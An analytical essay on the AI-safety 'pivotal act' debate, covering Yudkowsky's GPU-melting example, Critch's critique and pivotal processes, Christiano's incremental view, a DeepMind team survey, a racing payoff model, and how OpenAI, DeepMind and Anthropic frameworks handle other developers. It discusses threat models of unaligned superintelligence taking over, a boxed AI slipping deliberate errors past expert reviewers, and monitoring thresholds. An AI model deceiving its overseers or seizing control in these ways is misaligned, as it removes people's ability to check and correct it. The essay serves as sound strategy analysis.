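The act Yudkowsky mentioned most often was to build tiny self-replicating machines, release them into the open air and have them melt every GPU, the kind of chip that runs most advanced AI. He did not recommend it, and it is a poor choice by his own minimality rule. The machines would run into countless complications working across the Earth's whole surface, and getting them to melt only GPUs would take an enormous amount of alignment work.

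He used the example because he thought it slightly overstated the power that an adequate act requires. He also expected every adequate act to be about as far outside acceptable politics as this one. When somebody asked how he dared propose it, he could truthfully answer that he had no plan to do it. He said he had an easier act in mind, but did not name it publicly.

The example is useful for testing alignment proposals. Yudkowsky would ask how a given method could align a system capable of shutting down all the world's GPUs. In his experience, many proposals then failed because the system was either too weak to do this or too powerful for the method to align.

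Readers still objected that other chips can do much of the same work, and that chip designers could study the machines and build something the machines fail to recognise. One reader asked how a swarm is supposed to know what a computer is. The reply was that anyone with this technology could make further moves to keep the situation under control. That is probably true, but it turns a single act into continuing enforcement. The case for a pivotal act is also hard to judge when its proposer rejects the only detailed example and the preferred one is secret.

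### Could a weak system do it?

In 2022 Yudkowsky argued that no AI weak enough to be harmless could perform a decisive act. He reasoned that some actors would resist being stopped, and that they are roughly as capable as the people trying to stop them. If those people can't succeed now, they need an AI that finds strategies they could not have found themselves. An AI that can do this is not weak enough to be harmless. Yudkowsky compared it to a nuclear core, which stays safe only while its operators maintain the right conditions.

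Developers couldn't train a system to burn all GPUs by letting it fail a million times, as they can with a game, because other people would notice the first few failures. The system would have to learn somewhere safe and then work in a very different and dangerous setting.

Yudkowsky's example of a weak act was using GPT-4 to improve public debate by posting scientifically literate arguments on Twitter. He thought this would be nice to have, but that even a very safe system of this kind would not stop Facebook's AI lab from destroying the world six months later.

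This argument is convincing against schemes like the Twitter one, but it doesn't prove that no weak act exists. Yudkowsky wrote that people had looked for such acts and found none. Bensinger, writing about the same list of arguments, complained that the communities most worried about AI had mostly avoided thinking about pivotal acts for years. If he was right, the search was not very thorough, and its failure is only modest evidence that there are no weak acts to find.

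The step from "people can't do this now" to "only a dangerously clever AI can" also leaves out quantity. A system no cleverer than a good engineer might still achieve what no existing team can, because a million copies of it could work day and night. Similarly, the fifty uploaded researchers achieve more because they run faster, not because they are any smarter than before. Their example shows that Yudkowsky's argument fails to distinguish too little time from too little intelligence, though it doesn't refute him, because creating the uploads requires advanced molecular machines.

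One reader proposed an AI smart enough to be useful but not smart enough to deceive people from inside a sealed computer. It would write an alignment textbook equal to twenty years of work by ten copies of the mathematician Terence Tao, and experts would check it. The plan depends on those experts spotting a deliberate error in work they could not have produced. Somebody would still have to use the textbook to stop careless developers.

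Yudkowsky said that if proving theorems, without having to explain them to anyone, were enough for a pivotal act, he would drop everything else and pursue that. But nobody knew which theorem would be enough. Arbital similarly argues that an AI sealed so tightly that it can only report whether a chosen theorem has a proof would help mathematicians a great deal but leave the AI race unchanged.

Politics is a bigger problem for the argument than any of these, because a worldwide ban on building superintelligence needs no AI. In 2021 Yudkowsky dismissed this option, saying that even a handful of major governments could not prevent somebody from building AGI unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it. MIRI now holds that the main way to avoid catastrophe is not to build superintelligence. If a ban could hold, people could take a sufficient step without dangerous AI, and would lack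 only the will to do it. The claim that there is no weak act is therefore partly a judgement about what governments will agree to. MIRI can still argue that a ban is unlikely, but that is a much weaker claim than that no such act exists.

### The objection that this means taking over the world

A pivotal act would stop every other developer on Earth without asking them, which sounds a lot like taking over the world. Bensinger's answer, pieced together from several discussions, is that the act aims only to end the acute risk period and leaves other decisions to humanity. He wrote that permanently locking in humanity's current, flawed idea of the good would itself be a massive existential catastrophe. The act preferred on Arbital likewise blocks hostile superintelligences only for a time and does only acceptable collateral damage.

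Bensinger didn't dismiss the usual moral rules, either. He told readers of the conversation with Ngo that they should probably first read an essay on why ends don't justify means among humans, and an explanation of the unilateralist's curse. The curse is that when many people can each take a risky step alone, the one who most overrates it decides for everybody. But he thought AGI could be an exception to the ordinary wisdom that heroic interventions seldom make complicated systems safer. People can't learn from a general rule that they are in the exceptional case, and they will die if they rely on it there.

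Scott Alexander, a blogger who writes often about AI risk, made a related argument. A team that finds it could destroy all competing AI projects can infer that AGI is here, that progress was fast, and that regulation was too weak to stop the team. Its rivals are probably close behind, and it should take the danger much more seriously than it did the day before. But a team that can defeat all its rivals at once may be so far ahead that it has time to consult somebody.

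Bensinger's answer deals well with the group's intentions but less well with its power. When a participant asked what would stop the nearest government from arresting the team and taking its AGI, Yudkowsky replied that a team with machines able to find and melt GPUs could probably melt other things with little extra work, or credibly threaten to. So a group able to perform the limited act could also coerce governments, and everyone else would have to trust it to stop where it promised.

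The defence also depends heavily on how likely extinction is without the act. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that he would accept an AGI that performed a pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. This was the least he would settle for, and he thought that developers who got this far could probably bring the risk below 5% with slightly more effort. A 50% chance of killing a billion people amounts to 500 million expected deaths. If AI otherwise has a 95% chance of killing all eight billion people, doing nothing leads to 7.6 billion expected deaths, far more than the act. If the chance is 5%, doing nothing leads to 400 million, fewer than the act. Counting future generations makes extinction worse and strengthens the case for acting, but somebody who thinks the danger is small and uncertain has good reason to be horrified by the proposal.

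### Difficulties inside the plan

*Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* describes how the people in charge might still end up in a hurry even if the act stops every rival project. In its scenario, a limited AI uploads a group of people with artificially enhanced intelligence, keeps them sane and permanently removes all outside competition. The group plans to study carefully what goals to give a far more powerful AI. Then the most recently enhanced members discover that the enhancement has changed their values. Because the others could notice at any time and vote to exclude them, these members push to launch the powerful AI immediately, before anyone has properly examined its goals.

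The details are contrived, but the mechanism is familiar from ordinary politics. The same post gives a simpler case in which launching the powerful AI requires two thirds of the vote. One faction has enough votes today but shrinks every year, so it has a reason to launch while it still can.

Haste could do great harm here. The post gives the example of a well-known proposal for combining everybody's values into one set of goals for an AI. The proposal would have given extra influence to people who want others to suffer, and this went unnoticed for years.

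John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected to an earlier title of the post, arguing that an act that doesn't buy ample time is not pivotal. Another reader pointed out that Arbital counts the fifty uploaded researchers as a pivotal act, though nothing guarantees that they will succeed. This dispute over a word exposes a practical problem, since a team may not be able to tell beforehand whether its act will be pivotal and has to accept the drawbacks either way.

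Yudkowsky has also said that alignment will not be solved in a few years, and that he would instead hope for something like enhanced human intelligence. If he is right, an act that delays the next AGI by two or three years achieves little. The delay would have to last until people had been made smarter and those people had solved the problem, and somebody would have to guard the power to enforce it throughout.

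It was never clear who would carry out the decisive act. MIRI had found no adequate project in 2017, and four years later Yudkowsky still thought nobody could run a sizeable, secret AI project staffed with trustworthy people. If 150 employees knew an idea and every system administrator could reach the code, he expected someone to leak the idea over a beer or copy the code once things visibly went wrong. He wished DeepMind would let some researchers work in closed groups, perhaps reporting only to Hassabis.

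Yudkowsky could not picture the owners of the big laboratories, or their governments, knowingly approving a pivotal act. The most he could imagine was Hassabis forming a secret team or making an emergency pact with Singapore. One participant doubted that Singapore would be enough, since larger states would be tempted to seize the AGI from a small country that had just destroyed a lot of other people's property. Yudkowsky admitted that he did not know how to solve this problem, though it looked less impossible to him than alignment. He told the other researchers that he saw no way to solve alignment through hard work alone, and that they could only try to be ready for a miracle.

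## The case against a decisive act

Yudkowsky doubted that the owners of the big laboratories would approve a pivotal act, and some of their safety researchers didn't want one either. In 2022 DeepMind's alignment team discussed "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky's list of 43 arguments explaining why he expected AI to kill everyone. Eight members rated how far they agreed with the arguments and added comments. Victoria Krakovna, who ran the survey, published the results that August as *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*.

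All eight had read the full list at some point, but some rated short summaries of the arguments. Their comments are anonymous, and they cautioned that they did not speak for DeepMind as a whole or for its wider community of safety researchers. Their team could make recommendations about DeepMind's projects but could not shut one down.

### How DeepMind's researchers rated the argument

Most of the team agreed with Yudkowsky that AI would not stop at the human level, that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over, and that some problems would appear only once systems were already dangerous. But the need for a pivotal act was among the four claims they disagreed with most. They thought the acute risk period had to be ended, but did not accept that a small number of actors had to end it with one discrete, unilateral action.

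The ratings in people's comments show how they split on the claims leading up to a pivotal act. Only four or five of the eight people commented on each claim, so the counts are incomplete.

| Claim in "AGI Ruin" | Agree or mostly agree | Unclear | Disagree or mostly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world can't just decide not to build AGI | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Building only weak AI is not enough | 2 | 0 | 3 |
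| Somebody has to perform a pivotal act | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| No weak system can perform one | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Performing one takes a system that could kill everybody | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The one person who mostly agreed that a pivotal act was necessary disliked the word "act" because it suggests a single fast move. They thought a strategy people can understand, carried out at human speed, would probably be enough. One of the two who answered "unclear" thought humans could end the acute risk period without an AGI.

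Three people agreed that no weak system could perform a pivotal act, though few thought one was needed. One of the three agreed only if the term means a "discrete, powerful, gameboard-flipping action", and another only if the act has to prevent any other AGI from ever existing. On those definitions, the claim is a reason not to attempt one. If a pivotal act requires a system that could kill everybody, and there are other ways to end the danger, a company should use those instead. Yudkowsky also holds that no weak system could perform a pivotal act, but he recommends attempting one because he thinks the other ways will fail.

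The strongest opponent in the survey listed better uses for an AGI, such as persuading people to adopt stronger restrictions, explaining the risks of misalignment, and improving alignment faster than capabilities. This person also thought the usual picture of a tiny group saving the world was close to backwards, because it is a tiny group that wants to build a very ambitious AGI, while most people would rather have many limited systems that still produce a lot of wealth.

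The alternatives are weak, though. Nobody who commented on worldwide cooperation was confident that it would work. One person thought Western laboratories could feasibly cooperate, and that this might end the acute risk period or at least buy time. Such cooperation would not bind developers elsewhere. The team also disagreed with his claim that a world on course to survive would have a plan by now. One commenter answered that, depending on what counts as a plan, either we already have one or many surviving worlds don't.

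As the team pointed out, people often agreed with an argument as written but not with what it implied about the danger, and the rating scale's single score could not separate the two. The survey also covered only eight colleagues from one team. It is good evidence that a pivotal act had little support among them, but poor evidence about anybody else. Krakovna had hoped that other groups would repeat the survey, but none did. More than a year later, she guessed that her colleagues' opinions had stayed about the same or moved towards disagreement, though she hadn't asked them again.

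Most of the team objected mainly that a pivotal act would probably not be necessary. They also thought that aiming at one was harmful, relying on an argument that the AI researcher Andrew Critch had published in April 2022.

### The damage an intention can do before anyone acts

Critch wrote *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) after hearing dozens of people argue that the first company with a safe AGI should use it to shut down all the others by force. Many were joking or half joking, but at least a dozen were serious. By force he meant violating, or threatening to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. His examples include hacking competitors and destroying their data, sending tiny robots to wreck their hardware, and flooding the media with machine-written campaigns against them.

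He asked readers to imagine a company that has held this intention for years but has no AGI yet. It has to hire people who can tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world, and those people find it hard to collaborate with other institutions in good faith. As the company grows, employees stop knowing one another, and a new employee who disagrees with the plan starts to look like a possible traitor. If the team does get a powerful system, they will feel pressure to use it quickly, before a competitor can stop them or prepare a defence.

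The chief executive would also have reason to distrust the employees. In a second post two months later, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch pointed out that employees willing to break into other companies for the greater good may also be willing to betray their own company. One of them might walk out with the AGI on a thumb drive because they have a different idea of what the greater good requires.

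Rival companies will find out about a plan for a decisive act, if only because staff change jobs. Critch expected them to fear for their property and even their physical safety, since an attack on their hardware could go wrong and hurt people. They would also see that whoever comes second loses all say over the future, including which approach to safety gets used. Both would push them to take more risks and finish sooner.

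A company with such a plan would also lose governments' help. Critch wanted companies to show their surprising new capabilities to influential outsiders well before AGI arrives, so that these people could help bring in regulation. Officials would seem to have little reason to trust a company that intends to cross their borders and destroy other people's computers. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, went further in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his 2022 response to "AGI Ruin", arguing that a company with enough power to restrict everybody's computers could also dictate a new world order, so existing states would be correct to see it as a threat to their existence. He thought Yudkowsky greatly underestimated how strongly governments would respond and how hard it would be for a developer to take over the world covertly.

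Critch accepts more of MIRI's reasoning than this suggests. He agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the first group to build a safe AGI lets everyone else continue, somebody else will probably build an unsafe one. But he would say that "the world" lets them continue, because he doesn't think stopping them is one group's job. He thinks humanity should develop ways of destroying AI hardware in an emergency, such as devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, but he objects to AGI companies planning to build them.

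One reader of *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* thought Critch had conceded too much, and asked why a leading company with a safe AGI couldn't protect people by making vaccines, deterring attackers and helping rivals to cooperate.

### Would governments do it instead?

John Wentworth replied to Critch with the example of gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Despite plenty of ideas for regulating this research and plenty of frightening demonstrations, the world still hasn't banned it. Wentworth expected AI to be harder, because the dangers are less obvious and there is far more money to be made. He accepted that planning a unilateral act causes problems but thought Critch had not compared it with any alternative. He judged that aiming for a unilateral act raised the chance of success by "multiple orders of magnitude", even allowing for how others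 would react.

If a company had a 50% chance of carrying out a pivotal act, Wentworth would be giving governments at most half a percent, and he didn't explain where his figure came from. Another reader doubted that the unilateral route was easier, since every government on Earth would treat the team as an enemy the day after it melted the GPUs. The team would have to defeat their armies and then either govern or win over the existing governments, which is not obviously easier than persuading them in the first place. About a year later, Wentworth wrote that he should probably lose some credit for his prediction because governments had moved slightly closer to stopping work on AI capabilities, though there was still no ban and he didn't expect one.

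Yudkowsky called Critch's idea of a shared emergency capability obviously impossible in real life, and told him to get gain-of-function research banned first. Critch replied that as an outside observer he might bet on Yudkowsky's side, but he didn't think it productive to give up on mainstream institutions. So he was not counting on governments to succeed. Even someone who thinks governments will probably fail can advise companies against planning a pivotal act, if the planning makes failure more likely.

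A reader suggested a compromise in which a company builds a safe AGI, tries to persuade governments to act, and keeps a unilateral shutdown in reserve in case they don't. Another reader pointed out that the company has to decide when persuasion has failed, and may decide this almost immediately if it fears that a rival is close. The reserve plan also causes most of the harm that Critch describes, because a rival who learns of it can't know how patient the company will be.

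Others thought that a company's intentions hardly matter, because once it has an aligned AGI it can ask the AGI whether a pivotal act is wise. If the company favoured one by mistake, the AGI would persuade the company not to attempt it. This is a fair point about the final decision, but in the years beforehand, the company's intentions can still affect its hiring and its rivals' decisions about how fast to go.

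### How a plan to shut down rivals rewards haste

To see how the racing argument works, suppose two companies are trying to build AGI, and each can be careful or hurry. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of finishing first. If only one hurries, it has a 75% chance of finishing first. A careful winner has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a winner that hurried has a 30% chance. A catastrophe is worth 0 to both companies, and winning without one is worth 100.

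Let *L* be what the losing company gets if there is no catastrophe. As an illustration, *L* might be 80 if the winner leaves the loser alone to stay in business as a profitable second-place company, and 20 if the winner destroys the loser's hardware and decides what happens next without it.

When both companies are careful, each has an expected payoff of 0.9 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × *L*), or 45 + 0.45*L*. If one hurries while its rival is careful, it wins safely with probability 0.75 × 0.7 and loses safely with probability 0.25 × 0.9, so its expected payoff is 52.5 + 0.225*L*. The payoffs in the other two cases are calculated the same way.

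| The company's choice | Expected value | Rival leaves the loser alone (*L* = 80) | Rival shuts the loser down (*L* = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, rival careful | 45 + 0.45*L* | 81 | 54 |
| Hurry, rival careful | 52.5 + 0.225*L* | 70.5 | 57 |
| Careful, rival hurries | 22.5 + 0.525*L* | 64.5 | 33 |
| Hurry, rival hurries | 35 + 0.35*L* | 63 | 42 |

Whatever its rival does, a company does better by being careful if the loser can carry on, and by hurrying if the winner will shut the loser down. In the second case, both companies hurry and each has an expected payoff of 42, although each would get 54 if both were careful. The chance of a catastrophe rises from 10% to 30%.

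If *L* is in the middle range, between about 33 and 71, each company does best by copying the other. Two careful companies could stay careful, but a believable rumour that one had started to hurry would be enough to make the other hurry too.

Now suppose only one of the two companies plans a pivotal act. Its rival faces *L* = 20 and hurries. The planner still faces *L* = 80, since nobody intends to shut it down, and it does slightly better by staying careful. It therefore finishes first only 25% of the time, and the overall chance of a catastrophe is 25%. The company's plan to protect the world from less careful developers has made it likely that a less careful developer wins.

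A plan makes no difference if the companies are already racing as fast as they can. One of Critch's readers thought they were, because there are so many other reasons to race. In the example, this would mean that *L* was below 33 before anyone mentioned a pivotal act. Scott Alexander, by contrast, argued that good people should be equally happy for any other good team to get the first powerful AGI, so good teams have no need to race one another. Their *L* would be close to 100 even if they got shut down. This argument works only if each team trusts the other's intentions and technical competence, and AI companies do not usually think so well of their competitors.

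The example also leaves out the purpose of a pivotal act, which is to stop later developers. Suppose that every developer is careful, nobody stops anybody, and each one who builds AGI has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With three developers, the total risk is 1 − 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or about 27%, which is below the 30% from two companies that hurry and a winner that then stops everyone else. With four, it is about 34%, and the hurried race becomes the safer option, provided that the pivotal act works and does no harm itself. Racing is therefore a serious objection to planning a pivotal act, but not a decisive one. Somebody who expects dozens of developers, and no other way of stopping them, could accept the race.

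### Critch's pivotal process

Critch still wanted a large change of course, but he wanted many institutions to bring it about together, which he called a pivotal process. His example was an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of electromagnetic pulse devices shuts down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part of it in their own territory.

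He thought this was safer because it happens piece by piece rather than changing the whole world at once. He also thought it more practical, since no laboratory has to fill up with people who think like villains, and nobody keeps alarming everyone else. He did not claim that this particular system would be enough, or that humanity would manage to coordinate on it.

Yudkowsky responded by asking who would run the world dictatorship that operates the pulse devices, and how it would monitor every computer. He also asked what would happen to countries that refused, and whether the plan included drones to kill political leaders who opposed it. He had chosen "burn all GPUs" as his own example to be frank that these things are scary, and he thought Critch's proposal sounded gentler only because it was vague. Another reader concluded from this that nobody had yet named a politically acceptable route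 to safety.

The details support Yudkowsky's view. A reader who works on hardware and software systems pointed out that a non-nuclear pulse device probably needs an explosive charge, so a network of them would be rather like a network of missiles. It would fire at whatever appears to be a rogue AI, but nobody has said what a rogue AI looks like from outside or how often the system would be wrong. If the suspicious computers were in China or Russia and the devices in the United States, a false alarm could mean an attack on a nuclear power.

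But an act still differs from a process, despite Yudkowsky's questions. A state that agrees to inspections of its data centres, as states have agreed to inspections of nuclear sites, is not under a dictatorship. The difference disappears only for states that refuse. A pivotal process is as gentle as Critch hopes if nearly every country joins, but if an important one stays out, the others have to coerce it or leave it outside the agreement.

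Bensinger thought the process might be too slow. He expected an AGI to destroy the world within a few years of somebody working out how to build one. He also expected careful projects to be slower than careless ones even without extra partners and committees, which would delay them further. He gave the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, whose restrictions on COVID-19 testing early in the pandemic reduced the harm from bad tests but did much more harm by limiting the supply of tests. Similarly, a company that refuses to consider a pivotal act may be less likely to cause a disaster itself without being any more likely to survive one.

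He was glad to see pivotal processes discussed and objected mainly to treating pivotal acts as shameful. He argued that if there is even a 10% chance that humanity will need one, people should be able to think it through in advance rather than improvise it at the last minute. Critch's argument gives a reason to be wary of this, since open discussion inside a company is part of what frightens its rivals. But his distinction between humanity and the companies helps a little, because academics or governments could study emergency shutdowns without any AGI developer planning to carry one out.

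Bensinger estimated that if the future gets saved, there is about a 2–5% chance that a pivotal process will be what saves it. The researcher he was arguing with gave about the same odds to deliberate pivotal acts.

### Whether modest contributions add up

Christiano rejected the idea that any particular act has to be pivotal. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* he gave three ways aligned AI could reduce the danger from unaligned AI. It could speed up alignment research, demonstrate the risk convincingly, and use up the "free energy" that an unaligned system might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. By "free energy" he meant something like easy opportunities that nobody has taken yet. If aligned systems have already claimed the cheap computing power and made the obvious inventions, a new unaligned system has less to exploit.

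He also doubted that any developer would ever be the only one with overwhelming power. Before any AI could defeat humanity with tiny machines, he expected somewhat weaker ones to have already transformed research or killed people by more ordinary means. He thought that by the time AI could double the pace of AI research, it should also be able to speed up alignment research a great deal. Yudkowsky expects the useful systems and the lethal ones to arrive much closer together. If Yudkowsky is right, there is little time for modest contributions, so their disagreement is largely about how quickly AI improves.

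Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that getting the world not to build powerful AI is a difficult policy problem, of a kind that countries have often failed to solve even when the stakes were clear. COVID-19 had lowered his confidence that humanity would rise to the challenge. He still gave such a policy much better odds than Yudkowsky gave survival. Preferring to seize decisive power, with its risk of misalignment, requires extreme confidence that ordinary politics will fail, and Christiano didn't think Yudkowsky knew enough about government to be that confident. But he stated most of these disagreements without much argument, so they are better evidence of what a well-informed opponent believed than of who is right.

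Measures that are not pivotal in MIRI's sense can still add up to a large reduction in risk. Suppose the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%, and ten separate measures each cut it by a fifth. Together they bring the yearly chance down to 10% × 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 1.1%, and the total risk over fifty years falls from more than 99% to about 42%. That would be an enormous achievement, but the acute risk period would continue because a catastrophe would still be possible every year. To end the period, people would have to keep finding new measures so that the yearly risk goes on falling. The measures also have to be fairly independent, because ten that all rely on the same trusted AI could fail at once.

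The concept of a pivotal act makes incremental progress hard to see. The danger from AI has many causes, and asking for a single act sufficient to reduce it may make the problem harder to solve, even though it is simpler to state. Engineers make a nuclear power station safe by adding many layers of protection, so that a fault in one part doesn't spread to the rest, rather than by finding one decisive intervention. In the discussion of *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Bensinger's opponent complained that the definition rules out asking which small shifts would together improve the overall situation, or what it would be worth to get another 20% of AI developers each year to take safety seriously.

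Bensinger had the opposite worry, that a plan with many steps and participants has more places to fail, and that its complexity can hide the fact that no step stops a dangerous AI. The power station's engineers know what a meltdown is and can calculate whether their layers of protection are enough to prevent one. Christiano offers no such calculation for AI, so his approach could greatly reduce the danger without anyone being able to tell when it was over.

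## What the companies' own plans say about the end of the danger

Readers can judge how fully a company has explained how the danger ends by asking four questions. What is its first very powerful system for? What stops the next developer from building a catastrophic one? How long does that have to keep working? And what is the end condition, the test for whether the acute risk period is over? People who reject a pivotal act need answers as much as MIRI does, because Christiano's many modest measures must also, at some point, be enough together to end the danger.

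Strategy statements, such as OpenAI's Charter, explain why a company is building AGI and how it hopes that will go. Safety frameworks cover how a company tests and protects its own models. A company that never addresses the four questions in its strategy statements has left a real gap, but its safety framework may omit them because they fall outside the framework's intended scope.

### OpenAI's changing answer

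OpenAI has given several different answers to the second question since 2018. In its Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for adequate precautions. It therefore promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

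That promise is unusual for a company, and keeping it would reduce the number of developers in the race. Suppose four careful developers each have a 95% chance of aligning their AGI, and a fifth, careless one has a 60% chance. If all five build AGI and a single failure is fatal, the chance that nothing goes wrong is 0.95<sup>4</sup> × 0.6, or about 49%. If the four careful developers merge into one project, the chance rises to 0.95 × 0.6, or 57%. Most of the remaining risk comes from the fifth developer. OpenAI would not assist a careless project, but it didn't say what it would do about one.

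The promise also depends on OpenAI admitting that a competitor is ahead and trustworthy, and on the competitor wanting the help. If all that worked, the joint project would have the lead that MIRI asked for in link 7a of its chain, but OpenAI did not explain what the project should do with its AGI.

By 2023 the promise had become one of several safeguards that Altman mentions in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the post whose draft Soares annotated, along with a cap on shareholders' returns and control by a nonprofit. He puts more weight on the coordinated slowdown, partly because society may need time to adapt. He also suggests independent audits, an agreement among the most advanced projects to limit how fast they increase their computing power, public standards for when to stop a training run, and government insight into the largest runs.

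These measures might restrain the next developer wherever companies or governments adopt them. But Altman names two possible catastrophes: a misaligned superintelligence and an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence. Such a regime is probably the developer least likely to slow down at OpenAI's request.

Altman's reason for not giving the first AGI a special job is that it "will be just a point along the continuum of intelligence". If he is right, no single system stands out as the first, so it makes little sense to ask what the first one is for. This is a fair objection to MIRI's wording, but somewhere along the continuum systems become able to cause a catastrophe, and developers reach that point at different times. A company can still explain what it would do after it reaches that point and before the next developer does.

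OpenAI's answer changed in April 2026. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) says he much prefers a future in which power is decentralised to one in which a handful of companies control superintelligence. OpenAI now wants "truly general AI" to be available as widely as possible. Altman had written on his blog that month that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that makes people do crazy things. Euronews (2026) reported that the only solution he saw was to share the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring.

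Euronews also concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer competitor. The new principles omit that promise, but the Charter, which contains it, was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. Altman commits in the principles to being transparent about when, how and why they change, but he doesn't mention the promise to step aside, so outsiders can't tell whether it is still in force.

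The two approaches are hard to combine because stepping aside concentrates AGI in one trusted project, which is more or less what Altman now warns against. His newer answer to the next developer is mostly to strengthen society. He writes that no AI lab can ensure a good future alone. His examples are countermeasures that work against any pathogen and the rapid use of AI to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure. These uses of a powerful system would protect people from somebody else's system, so the principles also partly answer the first question.

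Altman also expects periods in which OpenAI has to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects until they have "sufficiently solved" serious problems, before it proceeds. That is roughly a condition for ending a pause, but he doesn't say how to judge whether a problem is "sufficiently solved" or what happens if another project wants to continue.

### A limit on how smart superintelligence gets

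OpenAI's most detailed answer so far is an essay by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, which Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* dates to 30 November 2026. In it, OpenAI proposes limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. OpenAI also wants developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they cross each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, the main criterion would be whether people can monitor the system.

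A threshold needs a measure that different companies can share. OpenAI suggests perplexity, alongside other evaluations, and calls it the closest approximation it has to a model's IQ. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If the *N* tokens that really come next had probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>N</sub>, then

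perplexity = (*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>N</sub>)<sup>−1/*N*</sup>

If a model assigns two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is (1/16)<sup>−1/2</sup>, or 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity. OpenAI has begun to publish how its models' perplexity has changed over time, although competitors could learn from the figures.

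Perplexity has the advantage of taking little compute to calculate. But the result depends on the test passage and on how a model splits text into tokens, and a model trained on the passage will score too well. Perplexity also measures only prediction, while a good part of what makes a system dangerous may come from later training and from the tools its developers connect to it. The biggest problem for the four questions is that outsiders can't place a developer on the scale if it keeps its figures secret.

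OpenAI writes that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders humanity's control, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment. It does not explain who would enforce the shared standards against a lab that refuses. The limits may rise, but they have no expiry date, so somebody would have to keep checking them for as long as anybody could build a stronger system. Protection may well have to last that long, but OpenAI doesn't say so explicitly.

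### What a safety framework is for

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is built around "critical capability levels", points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. Under the February 2025 version, DeepMind runs tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches one. After an alert, staff draw up a response plan. Before general release, a company council must approve a safety case, which is a structured argument that the protections are adequate. If DeepMind can't provide adequate protection, it might pause release or further development. DeepMind has since widened the framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and use inside the company, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on AI companies.

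Almost all of this concerns DeepMind's own models, so a catastrophe caused by another developer would not mean that the framework had failed. The framework is not meant to explain how the acute risk period ends, so it is unfair to criticise it for lacking an end condition.

DeepMind did look beyond its own models in one respect. It pointed out that some protections, especially security, help society only if other laboratories adopt them too. Securing one company's model achieves little if a thief can steal an equally capable one from another. DeepMind also recommended security levels to the rest of the industry.

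Its researchers came closer to MIRI's question in a 2025 paper on technical AGI safety. They divided severe risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and worked on the first two. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, so no single developer could prevent them by fixing its own system. A race between careful and careless developers fits that description. The researchers left structural risks out because a developer acting alone can do much less about them, and they often call for new norms or institutions.

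That is a reasonable boundary for a technical paper. But neither the paper nor the framework can serve as DeepMind's answer to the charge, because both exclude the next developer from their scope. If the company has an answer, it belongs in a statement of strategy.

### When a framework depends on competitors

Anthropic published the first framework of this type in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says the framework's purpose is to describe how Anthropic intends to assess and mitigate potentially catastrophic risks from its own models. GovAI counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic (2026) called its policy a "voluntary framework" when it announced version 3.0 that February. By that description, the hospital comparison applies to Anthropic too.

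Anthropic's policy does address other developers. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, opens with recommendations for safety across the industry and has an appendix of "Commitments Related to Competitors". In an earlier version, from May 2025, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without comparable protection. It reasoned that it would then be adding only a little to the total risk. If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted comparable clauses.

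The reasoning is sound for some kinds of misuse. A terrorist who can already get help with a weapon from the careless developer's model gains little from a second model. The reasoning is much weaker for misalignment, because each powerful system is a separate chance of disaster. Suppose the careless developer has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and Anthropic has a 1% chance with full safeguards and a 5% chance with reduced ones. If the two risks are independent, reducing the safeguards raises the total risk by 3.2 percentage points, from 20.8% (1 − 0.8 × 0.99) to 24% (1 − 0.8 × 0.95). Without the careless developer, the same decision would add 4 points, so the other company's carelessness does little to justify Anthropic's reducing its safeguards.

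Such clauses weaken the defence that a framework is only about one company's models. Under them, the company might respond to a careless developer by carrying on with weaker protection and asking the government for help. That answers the second question, but the answer is discouraging because the next developer's recklessness makes existing developers less restrained.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if they approached certain red lines, in some cases by making the pledge depend on what competitors do. GovAI thinks it is better, on balance, for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice, but it worries that others will treat the change as an excuse. Both points seem right to the extent that a pledge protects nobody if no one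 means to keep it. But a company that has concluded it can't pause alone has even more reason to explain what would lead all the companies to pause.

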